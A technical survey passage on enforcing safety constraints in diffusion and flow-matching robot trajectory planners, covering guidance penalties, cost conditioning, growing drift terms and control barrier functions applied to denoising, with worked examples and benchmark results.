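# Enforcing safety constraints on trajectories generated by diffusion planners

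## How a diffusion planner works and what makes its plans safe

A diffusion planner is a generative model that produces a robot's future motion as one complete sequence of states, often with the matching actions, by removing noise step by step from a random sequence. Roboticists adopted the method from image generation because it handles demonstrations that solve the same task in different ways and doesn't need a hand-written cost function. However, the procedure doesn't explicitly represent obstacles or torque limits. The model reproduces such limits only to the extent that its training examples showed them, so a plan that looks sensible can still pass through a wall.

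*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, the planner on which most of the safety work builds. Earlier learned planners usually paired a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action with an optimizer that uses the model to search for good actions. Small prediction errors add up over a long horizon, and the optimizer tends to find actions whose value the model overestimates. Diffuser combines prediction and optimization in one model, so it plans by sampling a trajectory.

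### Denoising a whole trajectory

Diffuser represents a trajectory as an array with one column per step of the motion:

$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \dots & s_H \\ a_0 & a_1 & \dots & a_H \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, $a_k$ is the action, and $H$ is the planning horizon. The model updates all columns together at every pass instead of rolling the motion forward from the first state, so a late state can affect an early one as easily as the reverse.

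Training starts from recorded trajectories and spoils them with noise. Let $\tau^0$ be a clean trajectory and $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_N$ a fixed schedule of numbers between 0 and 1. Each of the $N$ forward steps shrinks the array slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

$$q(\tau^i \mid \tau^{i-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_i}\,\tau^{i-1},\ \beta_i I\right)$$

Because every step is Gaussian, one formula gives the result of the first $i$ steps at once. With $\alpha_i = 1-\beta_i$ and $\bar\alpha_i = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_i$,

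$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The schedule makes $\bar\alpha_N$ almost zero, so $\tau^N$ is practically pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ is trained to predict the noise from the noisy array $\tau^i$ and the step number $i$ by minimizing the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\|^2$.

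Planning runs the process backwards. The planner draws a random array $\tau^N$ and applies the reverse step $N$ times:

$$p_\theta(\tau^{i-1} \mid \tau^i) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_\theta(\tau^i, i),\ \sigma_i^2 I\right)$$

$$\mu_\theta(\tau^i, i) = \frac{\tau^i}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}} - \frac{\beta_i\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)}{\sqrt{\alpha_i\,(1-\bar\alpha_i)}}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \beta_i\,\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{i-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_i}$$

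In each reverse step, the mean comes from the trained network, and the noise schedule sets the variance, which is not learned. Many safety methods modify this step, either by shifting the mean or by moving the sample after the noise is added.

A useful plan has to begin at the robot's current state. Diffuser ensures this with inpainting, a technique from image models. After each denoising step, the planner overwrites $s_0$ with the measured state, and later steps adjust the other columns to fit it. In navigation tasks, the planner also overwrites the last state with the goal.

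The robot then usually follows the plan by receding-horizon execution. It carries out the first action, measures the new state, discards the rest of the plan and samples a new one. *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) samples four candidate plans of eight states at every control step, with 20 denoising steps each, and applies one action from one of them. Other planners generate only the states and leave the actions to a tracking controller. Some experiments do not replan. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) ran rival planners without replanning on tasks with a fixed start and goal, because those models had trained on full-length trajectories and could not plan the shorter remainder from partway through. A violation rate from such a test applies to a robot that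 follows its first plan to the end.

Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, replaces the chain of noisy steps with an ordinary differential equation. A time variable $t$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished trajectory), and a network $v_\theta$ gives the velocity at which the whole array $y$ moves: $dy/dt = v_\theta(y, t)$. For training, Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, join a noise array $z$ to a recorded trajectory $\tau$ by the straight line $(1-t)z + t\tau$. The velocity along that line is constant, and the network learns to match it by minimizing

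$$\mathbb{E}\,\left\| v_\theta\big((1-t)z + t\tau,\ t\big) - (\tau - z) \right\|^2$$

The planner samples a plan by starting from a random array $z$ and repeatedly adding $\Delta t \cdot v_\theta(y,t)$ to it. A few large steps, sometimes a single one, give a usable plan. All the randomness comes from the starting array, and the planner keeps the start state fixed by setting $v_\theta$ to zero for that state.

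### Two clocks

A diffusion planner uses diffusion time to index the denoising steps and planning time to index the steps of the planned motion. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows Diffuser in writing diffusion time as a superscript and planning time as a subscript, so $\tau^i_k$ is the plan's $k$-th state when $i$ denoising steps remain. The variable $t$ in flow matching is also a diffusion time, but it increases to 1, whereas $i$ decreases to 0.

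The states form a grid, with physical time along each row and denoising steps from one row to the next. On the largest maze that Jang and colleagues use, a plan has 384 steps and the planners they compare against take 256 denoising steps, which makes about 98,000 intermediate states. Only the 384 states in the final row might be executed. Moving along that row, from $\tau^0_k$ to $\tau^0_{k+1}$, takes the robot one physical step, and its motors limit how far it gets. A denoising step, from $\tau^i_k$ to $\tau^{i-1}_k$, revises the proposed state for the same moment, so no physical law limits the size of the revision.

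A control barrier function is a well-tested tool from control theory for keeping a moving system inside a safe region. It normally works in planning time, where the system starts out safe and a controller stops it from crossing the boundary. A denoising run starts from Gaussian noise, and Xiao and colleagues note that some of its states are very likely to violate the constraint initially. Their SafeDiffuser therefore applies the control barrier function along diffusion time and requires the states to become safe before denoising ends.

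Later work disputes the value of this kind of guarantee. According to *PC-Diffuser* (2026), which proposes a safety filter for diffusion planners, the executed trajectory has no formal certificate because the diffusion index is not the time in which the system moves. Yang and colleagues object that the robot never executes the intermediate samples, so constraining them adds nothing to the certificate and distorts what the model learned. Jang and colleagues remove the mismatch between diffusion steps and physical time with a planner that generates one state per sampling step, in the order the robot will reach them.

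### Three requirements on a plan

Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2026), in *SAD-Flower*, write down what a plan must satisfy at every planning step:

$$s_k \in \mathbb{S}, \qquad a_k \in \mathbb{A}, \qquad s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k)$$

The first condition, safety, requires every planned state to lie in the safe set $\mathbb{S}$, which contains the states that break no constraint. Most methods describe this set by a known function $b$ that is zero or positive exactly on those states. For a round obstacle, $b$ can be the distance to the centre minus the radius. The second condition, admissibility, requires each action to stay within what the motors can deliver. The third, dynamic consistency, requires each planned state to follow from the previous state and action under the system's dynamics $f$. The gap $\|s_{k+1} - f(s_k, a_k)\|$ is the dynamic consistency error.

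A planner can check the first two conditions one column at a time. The third depends on neighbouring columns, so correcting one column can violate it. For example, if a planner moves state 12 by 20 cm to get it out of an obstacle but leaves states 11 and 13 unchanged, every state may be safe, but the robot would have to jump to follow the plan. In mazes, this failure often leaves points stuck to an obstacle's edge with a gap before the next point, which is known in the literature as a local trap.

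A plan is dynamically feasible if some sequence of allowed actions produces its states, even if those are not the actions listed in the plan. A robot whose tracking controller computes its own actions can therefore still use a plan whose states and actions match poorly, but a robot that applies the first planned action directly will drift off course.

### The recurring test tasks

Most of the evidence comes from a small set of benchmarks, usually in simulation:

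- In Maze2D, a point mass moves from a start to a goal through a walled maze of one of three sizes (Umaze, Medium and Large), often with extra obstacles that the training data did not contain.
- In Hopper and Walker2d, a one-legged and a two-legged robot earn reward for moving forward quickly, while a ceiling on the height of the torso works against the jumping and striding that bring the reward.
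- In block stacking, a Kuka robot arm with seven joints piles up blocks, and in the version that Huang and colleagues use it must avoid colliding with itself.
- In Avoiding, the tip of a robot arm travels past six obstacles to a finish line, and the training set, as *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) describes it, holds 96 demonstrations, four for each of 24 routes.
- In F1TENTH racing, a small model race car drives around a track with obstacles on it, mostly in a simulator, although *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition* (2025) reports runs on a real car among moving obstacles.

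### Safe plans and safe executions

Plan-level safety means that every state in the generated trajectory lies in the safe set, while execution-level safety requires this of every state the system actually reaches. The real state $x_t$ evolves as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t) + w_t$, where $f$ is the dynamics model and $w_t$ is the combined effect of everything it omits, such as tyre slip or the lag of a low-level controller. Because of $w_t$, even a plan that meets all three requirements under $f$ can lead to a violation when executed. If the plan is not dynamically consistent, the real path departs from it even when $w_t$ is zero.

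In F1TENTH runs by Jang and colleagues on a track modelled on the Budapest circuit, the plans cleared the obstacle by 6 to 12 cm, but the car strayed from the plan by about 17 cm and in some runs entered the forbidden zone. A plan can also be unsafe between waypoints, because it lists states only at discrete moments and the straight line between two safe states can clip the corner of an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues address only the discrete states and leave the intervals to a lower-level controller. The conclusion of their 2023 preprint, *SafeDiffuser*, notes a gap between planning and control with diffusion models.

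Plan-level safety is also not strictly necessary for safe execution. Under receding-horizon execution, the robot carries out only the first action of each plan before replanning, so a later plan can steer around an unsafe state near the end of an earlier one. A report of "zero violations" may refer to plans or to executed trajectories, and the gap between the two measured violation rates is one of the main differences between methods.

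### Safe training data and unseen constraints

Training a diffusion planner only on safe trajectories helps, but it does not guarantee safe plans. *Cold Diffusion on the Replay Buffer* (2023) presents a planner that needs no description of the constraints because the expert trajectories it learns from contain no infeasible states. In Maze2D, the demonstrations come from a planner that steers a point mass through the maze, so none of them crosses a wall. Yet Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, found Diffuser plans that pass through walls on the Large map. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) reports the same problem and finds it worst on that map.

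Diffusion planners can produce paths through walls partly because every reverse step except the last adds Gaussian noise, which gives some probability to every region, including walls. The network also only approximates the distribution of the data, as Römer and colleagues point out. The training loss does little to correct this because it averages squared errors over the whole array, so a path one centimetre inside a wall scores about as well as a path one centimetre outside it. Diffuser can also stitch pieces of different demonstrations into a new route, which is much of its appeal, but some of the joins can be bad. Lee and colleagues found a sign that the faulty plans lie away from the training data. When they added noise to finished plans and let the model denoise them again, the plans through walls ended up further from their original versions than ordinary plans did.

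Constraints that first appear at test time are harder still. When developers know a constraint in advance, they can add a penalty to the training loss, or label the data and condition the model on the label. Neither method works for an obstacle that appears after training or a torque limit that someone lowers later. In their Avoiding experiments, Römer and colleagues added new forbidden zones in three layouts, which only 10.4, 4.2 and 7.3 percent of the demonstrations already avoided. Plain Diffuser reached the finish line in every run but avoided the new zones in only 7 percent of them. That is close to the share among the demonstrations, and roughly what we should expect from a model that imitates them faithfully.

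Drawing many plans and discarding the unsafe ones can still leave the planner without a safe plan. If 7 percent of samples were safe and the planner drew four at a time, all four would be unsafe about three-quarters of the time ($0.93^4 \approx 0.75$), and the same risk would recur at every control step. Huang and colleagues used this approach with a flow-matching model and still measured safety violations on all five tasks they tested.

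The remaining option is to change the samples themselves. However, a new constraint may require trajectories that the model rarely or never saw in training, and the further a correction moves the array, the less reliable the network's next prediction becomes. If the planner corrects only after the last denoising step, the model cannot adjust the rest of the trajectory to fit the change. If it corrects at the first steps, it is changing an array that is still mostly noise.

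## Guidance: steering samples with a penalty

Guidance adds a small push to every denoising step in the direction that lowers a penalty, such as the depth of a path inside an obstacle. This makes unsafe trajectories less likely but does not rule them out.

There is a good probabilistic argument for doing it this way. Let $p(\tau)$ be the distribution of trajectories that the planner learned from demonstrations, and let $p(S \mid \tau)$ be the probability that $\tau$ is safe. Bayes' rule gives

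$$p(\tau \mid S) \propto p(\tau)\, p(S \mid \tau)$$

The right-hand side is the learned trajectory distribution with unsafe trajectories given less weight. Two equally safe trajectories keep their original odds relative to each other. If $p(S \mid \tau)$ were 1 for safe trajectories and 0 for the rest, a planner sampling from this product would act as the demonstrators did when they acted safely.

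Guidance is also flexible and takes little computation. It requires only the gradient of $\log p(S \mid \tau)$, so a developer can use any differentiable cost function, add several together, or write a new one for an obstacle that appeared after training, all without retraining the network. The basic version doesn't require a dynamics model either, because $p(\tau)$ already assigns higher probability to state sequences like those in the data. Each denoising step takes one extra gradient, whereas a method with hard constraints usually has to solve an optimization problem. *CoBL-Diffusion* (Mizuta and Leung, 2024) uses guidance instead of quadratic programs to reduce computation and because a quadratic program may have no solution.

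### The guided step

Diffuser draws each new array from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_i^2 I$. Conditioning on safety multiplies that Gaussian by $p(S \mid \tau^{i-1})$, so the logarithm of the new density is

$$-\frac{\|\tau^{i-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log p(S \mid \tau^{i-1}) + \text{const}$$

The second term can have any shape, which would make sampling difficult. Guidance replaces it with its tangent at the mean. Writing $g$ for the gradient of $\log p(S \mid \tau)$ at $\tau = \mu$ and completing the square,

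$$-\frac{\|\tau^{i-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + (\tau^{i-1}-\mu)^\top g = -\frac{\|\tau^{i-1}-\mu-\sigma_i^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \text{const}$$

This is a Gaussian again, with the same variance and a shifted mean:

$$p(\tau^{i-1} \mid \tau^i, S) \approx \mathcal{N}\left(\mu + \sigma_i^2\, g,\ \sigma_i^2 I\right)$$

If the safety probability has the form $\exp(-\lambda c(\tau))$ for a cost $c$ and a weight $\lambda$, then $g = -\lambda \nabla c(\mu)$, and the shift is a gradient-descent step on the cost.

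The tangent approximates the cost well only if the cost changes smoothly over one step. An exact safe-or-unsafe label has zero gradient almost everywhere, so a developer has to replace it with a smooth penalty, and sampling then no longer targets the ideal conditional distribution.

Another approximation concerns noise. The cost describes finished trajectories, but the step applies to a noisy one, and early in denoising the array resembles no path at all. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models*, point out that gradients taken there vary wildly and give unreliable directions. Their remedy is to evaluate the cost on the network's current guess at the clean trajectory,

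$$\hat\tau^0 = \frac{\tau^i - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}$$

The factor $\sigma_i^2$ shrinks toward the end of denoising and, under the schedule given earlier, is exactly zero at the last step, so the push is weakest when the trajectory takes its final form. Mizuta and Leung therefore drop the factor, which has the same effect as letting the weight $\lambda$ grow in proportion to $1/\sigma_i^2$.

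### Cost gradients and barrier-shaped costs

CoBL-Diffusion plans a robot's path among walking people. Its cost takes its shape from a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, instead of penalizing closeness alone. With $h$ equal to the squared distance to a pedestrian minus a squared radius $r^2$, the condition is

$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. For illustration, take $r = 1$ m and $\alpha(h) = h$ per second. A robot 2 m from the pedestrian may then close the gap at up to 0.75 m/s, but at 1.2 m the limit falls to 0.18 m/s. Wherever a planned action breaks the condition, the planner adds the gradient of the left-hand side to the denoising step, and it leaves the other actions alone. A second term of the same kind pulls the robot towards its goal.

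Mizuta and Leung ran 200 simulations in a recorded scene with eight pedestrians, and one (0.5 percent) ended in a collision. Replacing the barrier term in the cost function with a plain distance penalty raised the collision rate to 42.5 percent, removing the goal term raised it to 20 percent, and writing both terms in discrete time raised it to 48 percent. In these runs, the robot knew every pedestrian's future path. When it knew only their current positions and velocities and assumed they would keep walking straight, it collided in 19.5 percent of runs.

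CoBL-Diffusion also needs a dynamics model, so it loses one of the advantages of guidance. The network generates only the actions, and the planner computes the states from them at every denoising step. The experiments used a very simple model, a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. Generating one plan took 4.8 seconds on average.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Trajectory Planning with CBF-guided Diffusion Model for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, apply barrier-shaped guidance to a drone that flies 14 kinds of aerobatic manoeuvre. Their planner, AeroTrajGen, turns the barrier condition into a smooth safety probability and adds its gradient to the predicted noise. They tested it in simulation on 200 six-second trajectories among three to five spherical obstacles, with and without a network component that takes the obstacles as input.

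| Obstacles as network input | Guidance | Maximum weight | Collisions | Mean position error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | none | – | 12.0% | 1.64 m | 29.5% |
| Yes | exponential | 2000 | 2.0% | 1.69 m | 31.5% |
| No | none | – | 99.0% | 0.36 m | 1.0% |
| No | exponential | 2000 | 46.5% | 0.57 m | 47.5% |
| No | exponential | 4000 | 8.5% | 0.69 m | 67.0% |
| No | logistic | 4000 | 0.0% | 0.98 m | 42.0% |

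Success means no collision, a position error that never reaches 2 m, and an endpoint within 1 m of the target.

The paper's main result is that guidance cuts collisions by 94.7 percent relative to the unguided baseline, but the reductions in its table are 83, 53, 91 and 100 percent. A 94.7 percent cut from the 99 percent baseline would leave about 5 percent of trajectories colliding, whereas the remaining rates in the table range from 0 to 46.5 percent, depending on the setting. The zero rate comes from 200 trajectories, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

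At the penalty weight that brought violations to zero, mean position error nearly tripled, and the share of flights that performed the requested manoeuvre correctly fell from 94 to 68 percent. Guidance at this weight no longer stays close to the learned behaviour, which was the strongest argument for using it.

### Why a fixed penalty leaves violations

Without obstacle input or guidance, AeroTrajGen's trajectories reached an average of 0.447 m inside an obstacle at their closest point. Guidance with a maximum weight of 2000 reduced this to 0.007 m, but almost half of the trajectories still collided.

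A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let $d$ be the depth of a planned point inside an obstacle. Suppose the learned model pulls the point towards a depth of 0.4 m with stiffness 1, so the inward force is $0.4 - d$. A quadratic penalty with stiffness 9 pushes the point out with force $9d$. The two forces balance when

$$0.4 - d = 9d, \qquad d = 0.04 \text{ m}$$

The point settles 4 cm inside the obstacle. For a general stiffness $w$ the depth is $0.4/(1+w)$, so raising the stiffness to 99 reduces it to 4 mm. No finite stiffness reduces it to zero, because the penalty's force is zero at the surface while the model's pull there is still 0.4. As the stiffness goes to infinity, the point approaches the boundary, which is where projection would put it.

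Developers usually respond by modelling the obstacle as larger than it is. Mizuta and Leung used a barrier radius of 1 m for a collision radius of 0.7 m, and AeroTrajGen adds 20 percent to each obstacle's radius. In the example, a margin of $m$ metres keeps the point outside the real obstacle as long as the model's target is no more than $9m$ metres inside it. A 5 cm margin is therefore enough for a target 0.4 m inside, but not for one 0.5 m inside. The right margin depends on how strongly the model's target conflicts with the constraint, which varies between scenes and is greatest for obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations.

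A penalty that rises linearly with depth pushes equally hard everywhere inside the unsafe region, so its force doesn't fade. It holds the point at the boundary if its slope exceeds the model's pull. However, the designer has to choose the slope without knowing the largest pull, and too large a slope makes the point jump back and forth across the boundary when the steps are finite.

### Conditioning on a cost limit

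Another approach, from offline safe reinforcement learning, teaches the planner about safety cost during training. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings in which every step has a reward and a safety cost. It should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost under a limit $L$, which the user may change after training.

An earlier planner of this kind, TREBI, used guidance as described above, sampling from $p(\tau)\exp(\beta(R(\tau) - nC(\tau)))$, where $R$ is total reward and $C$ total cost. The number $n$ is a fixed penalty weight, so a new limit calls for new tuning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*, propose to separate the two roles. Their Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner targets

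$$p(\tau \mid C(\tau) \le L)\,\exp(\beta R(\tau))$$

Here the limit determines which trajectories are eligible, and reward only ranks them. The reward term still enters as a gradient. The limit enters by classifier-free guidance, a technique in which one network learns to denoise both with a label and without it. At sampling time the planner combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i, L) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i, \varnothing)$$

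By Bayes' rule, the difference between the labelled and unlabelled predictions is proportional to the gradient of $\log p(L \mid \tau^i)$, so the planner gets its safety gradient from the denoising network and needs no separate cost classifier. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on most tasks, but their three-page abstract contains no scores.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same division of labour. They found that the correlation between a cost classifier's predictions for noisy trajectories and the true cost was low and unstable across several tasks. They tested their planner, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion, on the 38 tasks of a standard benchmark with a cost limit of 10. Its average cost stayed within the limit on 36 tasks, compared with 15 for TREBI. One trained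 model handled limits of 10, 20 and 30, as well as a limit that changed during an episode.

To test whether the roles of cost and reward matter, Chen and colleagues swapped them, using the cost as a gradient and the reward as a label. This version exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they tried, by factors of 1.1 to 9.4. This is the clearest evidence in the group that a gradient is a poor way to enforce a limit.

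The reward gradient can still override the label. In many recordings, the trajectories with the highest reward also have high cost, because a faster car earns more reward and collides more often. On driving tasks with a weak label weight of 1, raising the reward weight eightfold increased the average cost from 14 to 184 percent of the limit. With a label weight of 8, the same change increased it only from 11 to 21 percent. Chen and colleagues also relabel the rewards. If a trajectory incurs any cost in the first few steps, which the robot executes before replanning, they set its reward label below that of every trajectory whose first few steps incur no cost.

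Staying within the limit is a weaker property than plan-level safety. The benchmark averages total cost over 60 episodes, so a planner can pass while some episodes exceed the limit, and a limit of 10 permits some unsafe steps in every episode. Conditioning also depends on cost labels in the training data, so a user can change the limit but not add a new kind of obstacle. Caution sometimes reduced reward substantially. On one walking task, the planner earned a normalized reward of 0.09, while a method that switches between several trained policies earned 0.80 within the same limit.

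### Drift terms that grow as denoising ends

In the one-dimensional example, a stiffness that rises without bound drives the remaining depth to zero. Naderiparizi, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Generative Modeling with Manually Bridged Diffusion Models*, build a method on this idea. They start from a distance function $\ell(\tau)$ that is zero on the safe set and positive elsewhere. To the model's own gradient at diffusion time $t$ they add the drift

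$$-\gamma(t)\,\nabla \ell(\tau)$$

where $\gamma$ is close to zero at the start of denoising and goes to infinity as $t$ goes to 0. The early steps stay almost untouched, so the model can choose the overall shape of the sample before the constraint takes hold.

With this drift, the combined gradient at time $t$ is the gradient of the log of a density proportional to $p_t(\tau)\exp(-\gamma(t)\ell(\tau))$. For an unsafe $\tau$, $\ell$ is positive, so the exponential goes to zero as $\gamma(t)$ grows without bound, and in the limit all the probability lies on the safe set. The proof assumes that the model's density is finite outside the safe set, that its gradient is continuous in time, and that the safe set has nonzero probability under the model, since reweighting cannot create safe trajectories that the model could never produce.

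However, the result concerns a sequence of densities, whereas a planner produces samples by running the reverse process in finite steps. Naderiparizi and colleagues state that their samples are not guaranteed to land in the safe set. One reason is that a stiffer penalty requires smaller gradient steps. In the example, a step of size $\eta$ is stable only if $\eta(1+w) < 2$, so a stiffness of 999 needs steps a hundred times smaller than a stiffness of 9 does. The researchers also describe tuning the step schedule, minimum noise level and drift scale as "fiddly", and say a typical failure yields "garbage samples that are 'safe.'"

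Their main experiment places up to 25 vehicles on a road map so that none overlap or leave the road. A standard diffusion model broke a rule in 23 percent of its samples, even though its training data contained no violations. Adding the growing drift to that model without further training eliminated the violations, but the model's score for fitting the data fell from −0.94 to −1.53 (higher is better). Training the model with the drift in place, and also giving the network the drift's direction as an input, left violations in 0.10 percent of samples and restored the score to −0.95. These samples are static vehicle positions, and Naderiparizi and colleagues leave trajectories to future work.

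Liang and colleagues reduce the training burden by freezing the original network and training only a small added module, and they extend the method to flow matching. They also show an intersection scene in which guidance without training reduced violations but left one vehicle off the road and made another accelerate abruptly in a right turn and nearly collide.

*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the growing drift to planners for self-driving cars. It keeps the planner frozen and trains a separate network to predict the distance function from the car's sensor features. The correction adjusts three coefficients of a smooth curve fitted to the waypoints, because moving waypoints one at a time would put kinks in the path. This correction can bend the path but not change the target speed.

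In execution-level tests, where the car drove 220 simulated routes rather than only planning them, BridgeGuard raised the success rate of the DiffusionDrive planner from 58.2 to 74.1 percent. The stronger BridgeDrive planner improved from 75.0 to 76.4 percent, a gain of three routes, which is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. BridgeDrive's driving score, a composite out of 100, rose more clearly, from 88.0 to 90.9.

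Qiu and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of the process ends in the safe set with probability 1. Their main assumptions are these:

- The distance function has bounded first and second derivatives and does not change with diffusion time.
- Near the end of denoising, the weight $\gamma(t)$ grows at least as fast as a constant divided by $t$, and the rest of the drift grows more slowly than that.
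- The average of $\|\nabla\ell\|^2$ over the samples is at least the average of $\ell$, so that samples far from safety feel a correspondingly strong push.

The planner that drove the car does not meet these conditions. It uses a learned distance function, a weight capped at a finite value and a limited number of steps, and Qiu and colleagues say that the guarantee does not carry over. The function they train on also violates the bound on second derivatives, because it has a corner at the obstacle's edge. Naderiparizi and colleagues had already noted that a proof for such functions would need a more general form of Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes.

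The condition on gradients matters most in practice. Squared distance to the nearest safe point satisfies it everywhere, since the gradient grows with depth. BridgeGuard's function instead flattens towards the middle of an obstacle. By its formula, a waypoint halfway between the centre of a parked car and its front bumper gets a push about 250 times weaker than one just inside the bumper. The deepest violations therefore receive some of the weakest corrections, which Qiu and colleagues list as one of the method's two main limitations.

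## Barrier functions applied to the denoising process

A control barrier function sets the minimum rate at which an unsafe state must recover, whereas a penalty pushes the state toward safety with a chosen strength. SafeDiffuser imposes this minimum rate as a hard constraint on each denoising step, and an optimizer finds the smallest change to the step that satisfies it. The guarantee covers each state of the finished plan separately, but most of the method's difficulties arise between neighbouring states.

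### Barrier functions in ordinary control

Control theorists often write a moving system as

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input that the controller chooses, $f(x)$ is the motion that happens without any input, and $g(x)$ describes how the input acts. The safe set is again $b(x) \ge 0$. As the system moves, $b$ changes at the rate $\nabla b^\top(f + g u)$, and the barrier condition, which CoBL-Diffusion used only to shape a penalty, puts a floor under this rate:

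$$\nabla b(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) + \alpha(b(x)) \ge 0$$

As before, $\alpha$ is increasing with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Often it is $\alpha(b) = \varepsilon b$ with a constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The function $b$ is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, at least one allowed input satisfies the condition.

At the boundary, $\alpha$ is zero, so $b$ cannot fall and the system cannot leave the safe set. This follows from a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Inside the safe set, $b$ may fall, but the maximum rate shrinks as $b$ nears zero. With $\alpha(b) = \varepsilon b$, it satisfies $b(t) \ge b(0)e^{-\varepsilon t}$, which stays positive. If the system starts outside the safe set, $\alpha(b)$ is negative and the condition forces $b$ to rise.

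Take a trolley that rolls towards a wall at whatever speed its driver commands, with $b$ equal to the distance to the wall and $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 per second. The condition says that the speed in metres per second may not exceed the distance in metres. A driver who commands 2 m/s notices nothing until the trolley is 2 m from the wall, and from then on the controller lowers the speed in proportion to the remaining distance. The controller finds this speed by solving

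$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition,}$$

where $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the driver's command. At any given state, $\nabla b$, $f$ and $g$ are just numbers, so the constraint is linear in $u$ and the problem is a quadratic program.

The hard part of designing $b$ is making sure that an allowed input always exists. A heavy trolley with weak brakes cannot stop in time, so plain distance is not a valid barrier function, and the designer has to include the stopping distance in $b$. If the input is a force and $b$ depends only on position, the input does not appear in the first derivative of $b$. Designers then differentiate again until it does, which gives a high-order control barrier function.

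### The denoising step as a control input

Both difficulties disappear in diffusion time, because a denoising step has no brakes and no inertia. Xiao and colleagues take the ordinary sample $\tau^j$ that the diffusion model draws from the previous array $\tau^{j+1}$ and write the change as a velocity, $\hat\nu^j = (\tau^j - \tau^{j+1})/\Delta\tau$, where $\Delta\tau$ is a small step of diffusion time. They then let a controller replace this velocity with another one, $\nu^j$. For the $k$-th state of the plan, the system is

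$$\dot\tau^j_k = \nu^j_k$$

The denoising process is like the trolley, except that it can move in any direction at any speed. In the general notation, $f$ is zero and $g$ is the identity matrix. The planner therefore needs no model of the robot, and the barrier condition can almost always be met when there is only one obstacle.

At the end of every denoising step, after the model has added its noise, SafeDiffuser solves

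$$\min_{\nu^j} \|\nu^j - \hat\nu^j\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(\tau^j_k)^\top \nu^j_k + \alpha\big(b(\tau^j_k)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } k$$

and moves the array with the solution. Steps that already satisfy the condition pass through unchanged.

Ordinary invariance requires a safe start, so Xiao and colleagues define a weaker property for denoising. A denoising process has finite-time diffusion invariance if there is some step $i$ such that $b(\tau^j_k) \ge 0$ for every state $k$ and every $j \le i$, meaning that all states are safe from step $i$ until the end. Because $i$ can be 0, the property requires only that the finished plan be safe, even if earlier arrays were unsafe.

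A general quadratic program takes time that grows with the cube of the number of variables, and solving one at every denoising step raised the time per step in the maze from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds. With a single obstacle the solution has a simple formula:

$$\nu^*_k = \hat\nu_k + \frac{\max\big(0,\ -\nabla b^\top \hat\nu_k - \alpha(b)\big)}{\|\nabla b\|^2}\,\nabla b$$

The numerator is the amount by which the model's velocity falls short of the condition, and the correction adds just enough velocity along the gradient to make up the shortfall. Suppose the obstacle is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with $b = x^2 + y^2 - 1$ and $\alpha(b) = b$, and a planned point sits just inside it at $(0.9, 0)$. There $b = -0.19$ and the gradient is $(1.8, 0)$, so the condition requires a horizontal velocity of at least $0.19/1.8 \approx 0.106$. If the model's own velocity is $(-0.1, 0.3)$, the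 corrected velocity is $(0.106, 0.3)$, which changes the inward motion but not the sideways motion.

Xiao and colleagues also give a formula for two constraints, which reduces the time per step to 0.007 seconds. When more than two constraints apply to a state, they use the two with the lowest values of $b$ and ignore the others for that step.

### Why the proof needed a margin

The 2023 preprint of *SafeDiffuser* used the condition as written above, with $\alpha(b) = \varepsilon b$ in the explicit case. For an unsafe state, let $V = -b$ be the size of the violation. The condition gives $\dot V \le -\varepsilon V$, so after $N$ denoising steps

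$$V_{\text{final}} \le V_{\text{initial}}\, e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

where each step counts as one unit of diffusion time. The bound shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so an unsafe state approaches the boundary without provably crossing it.

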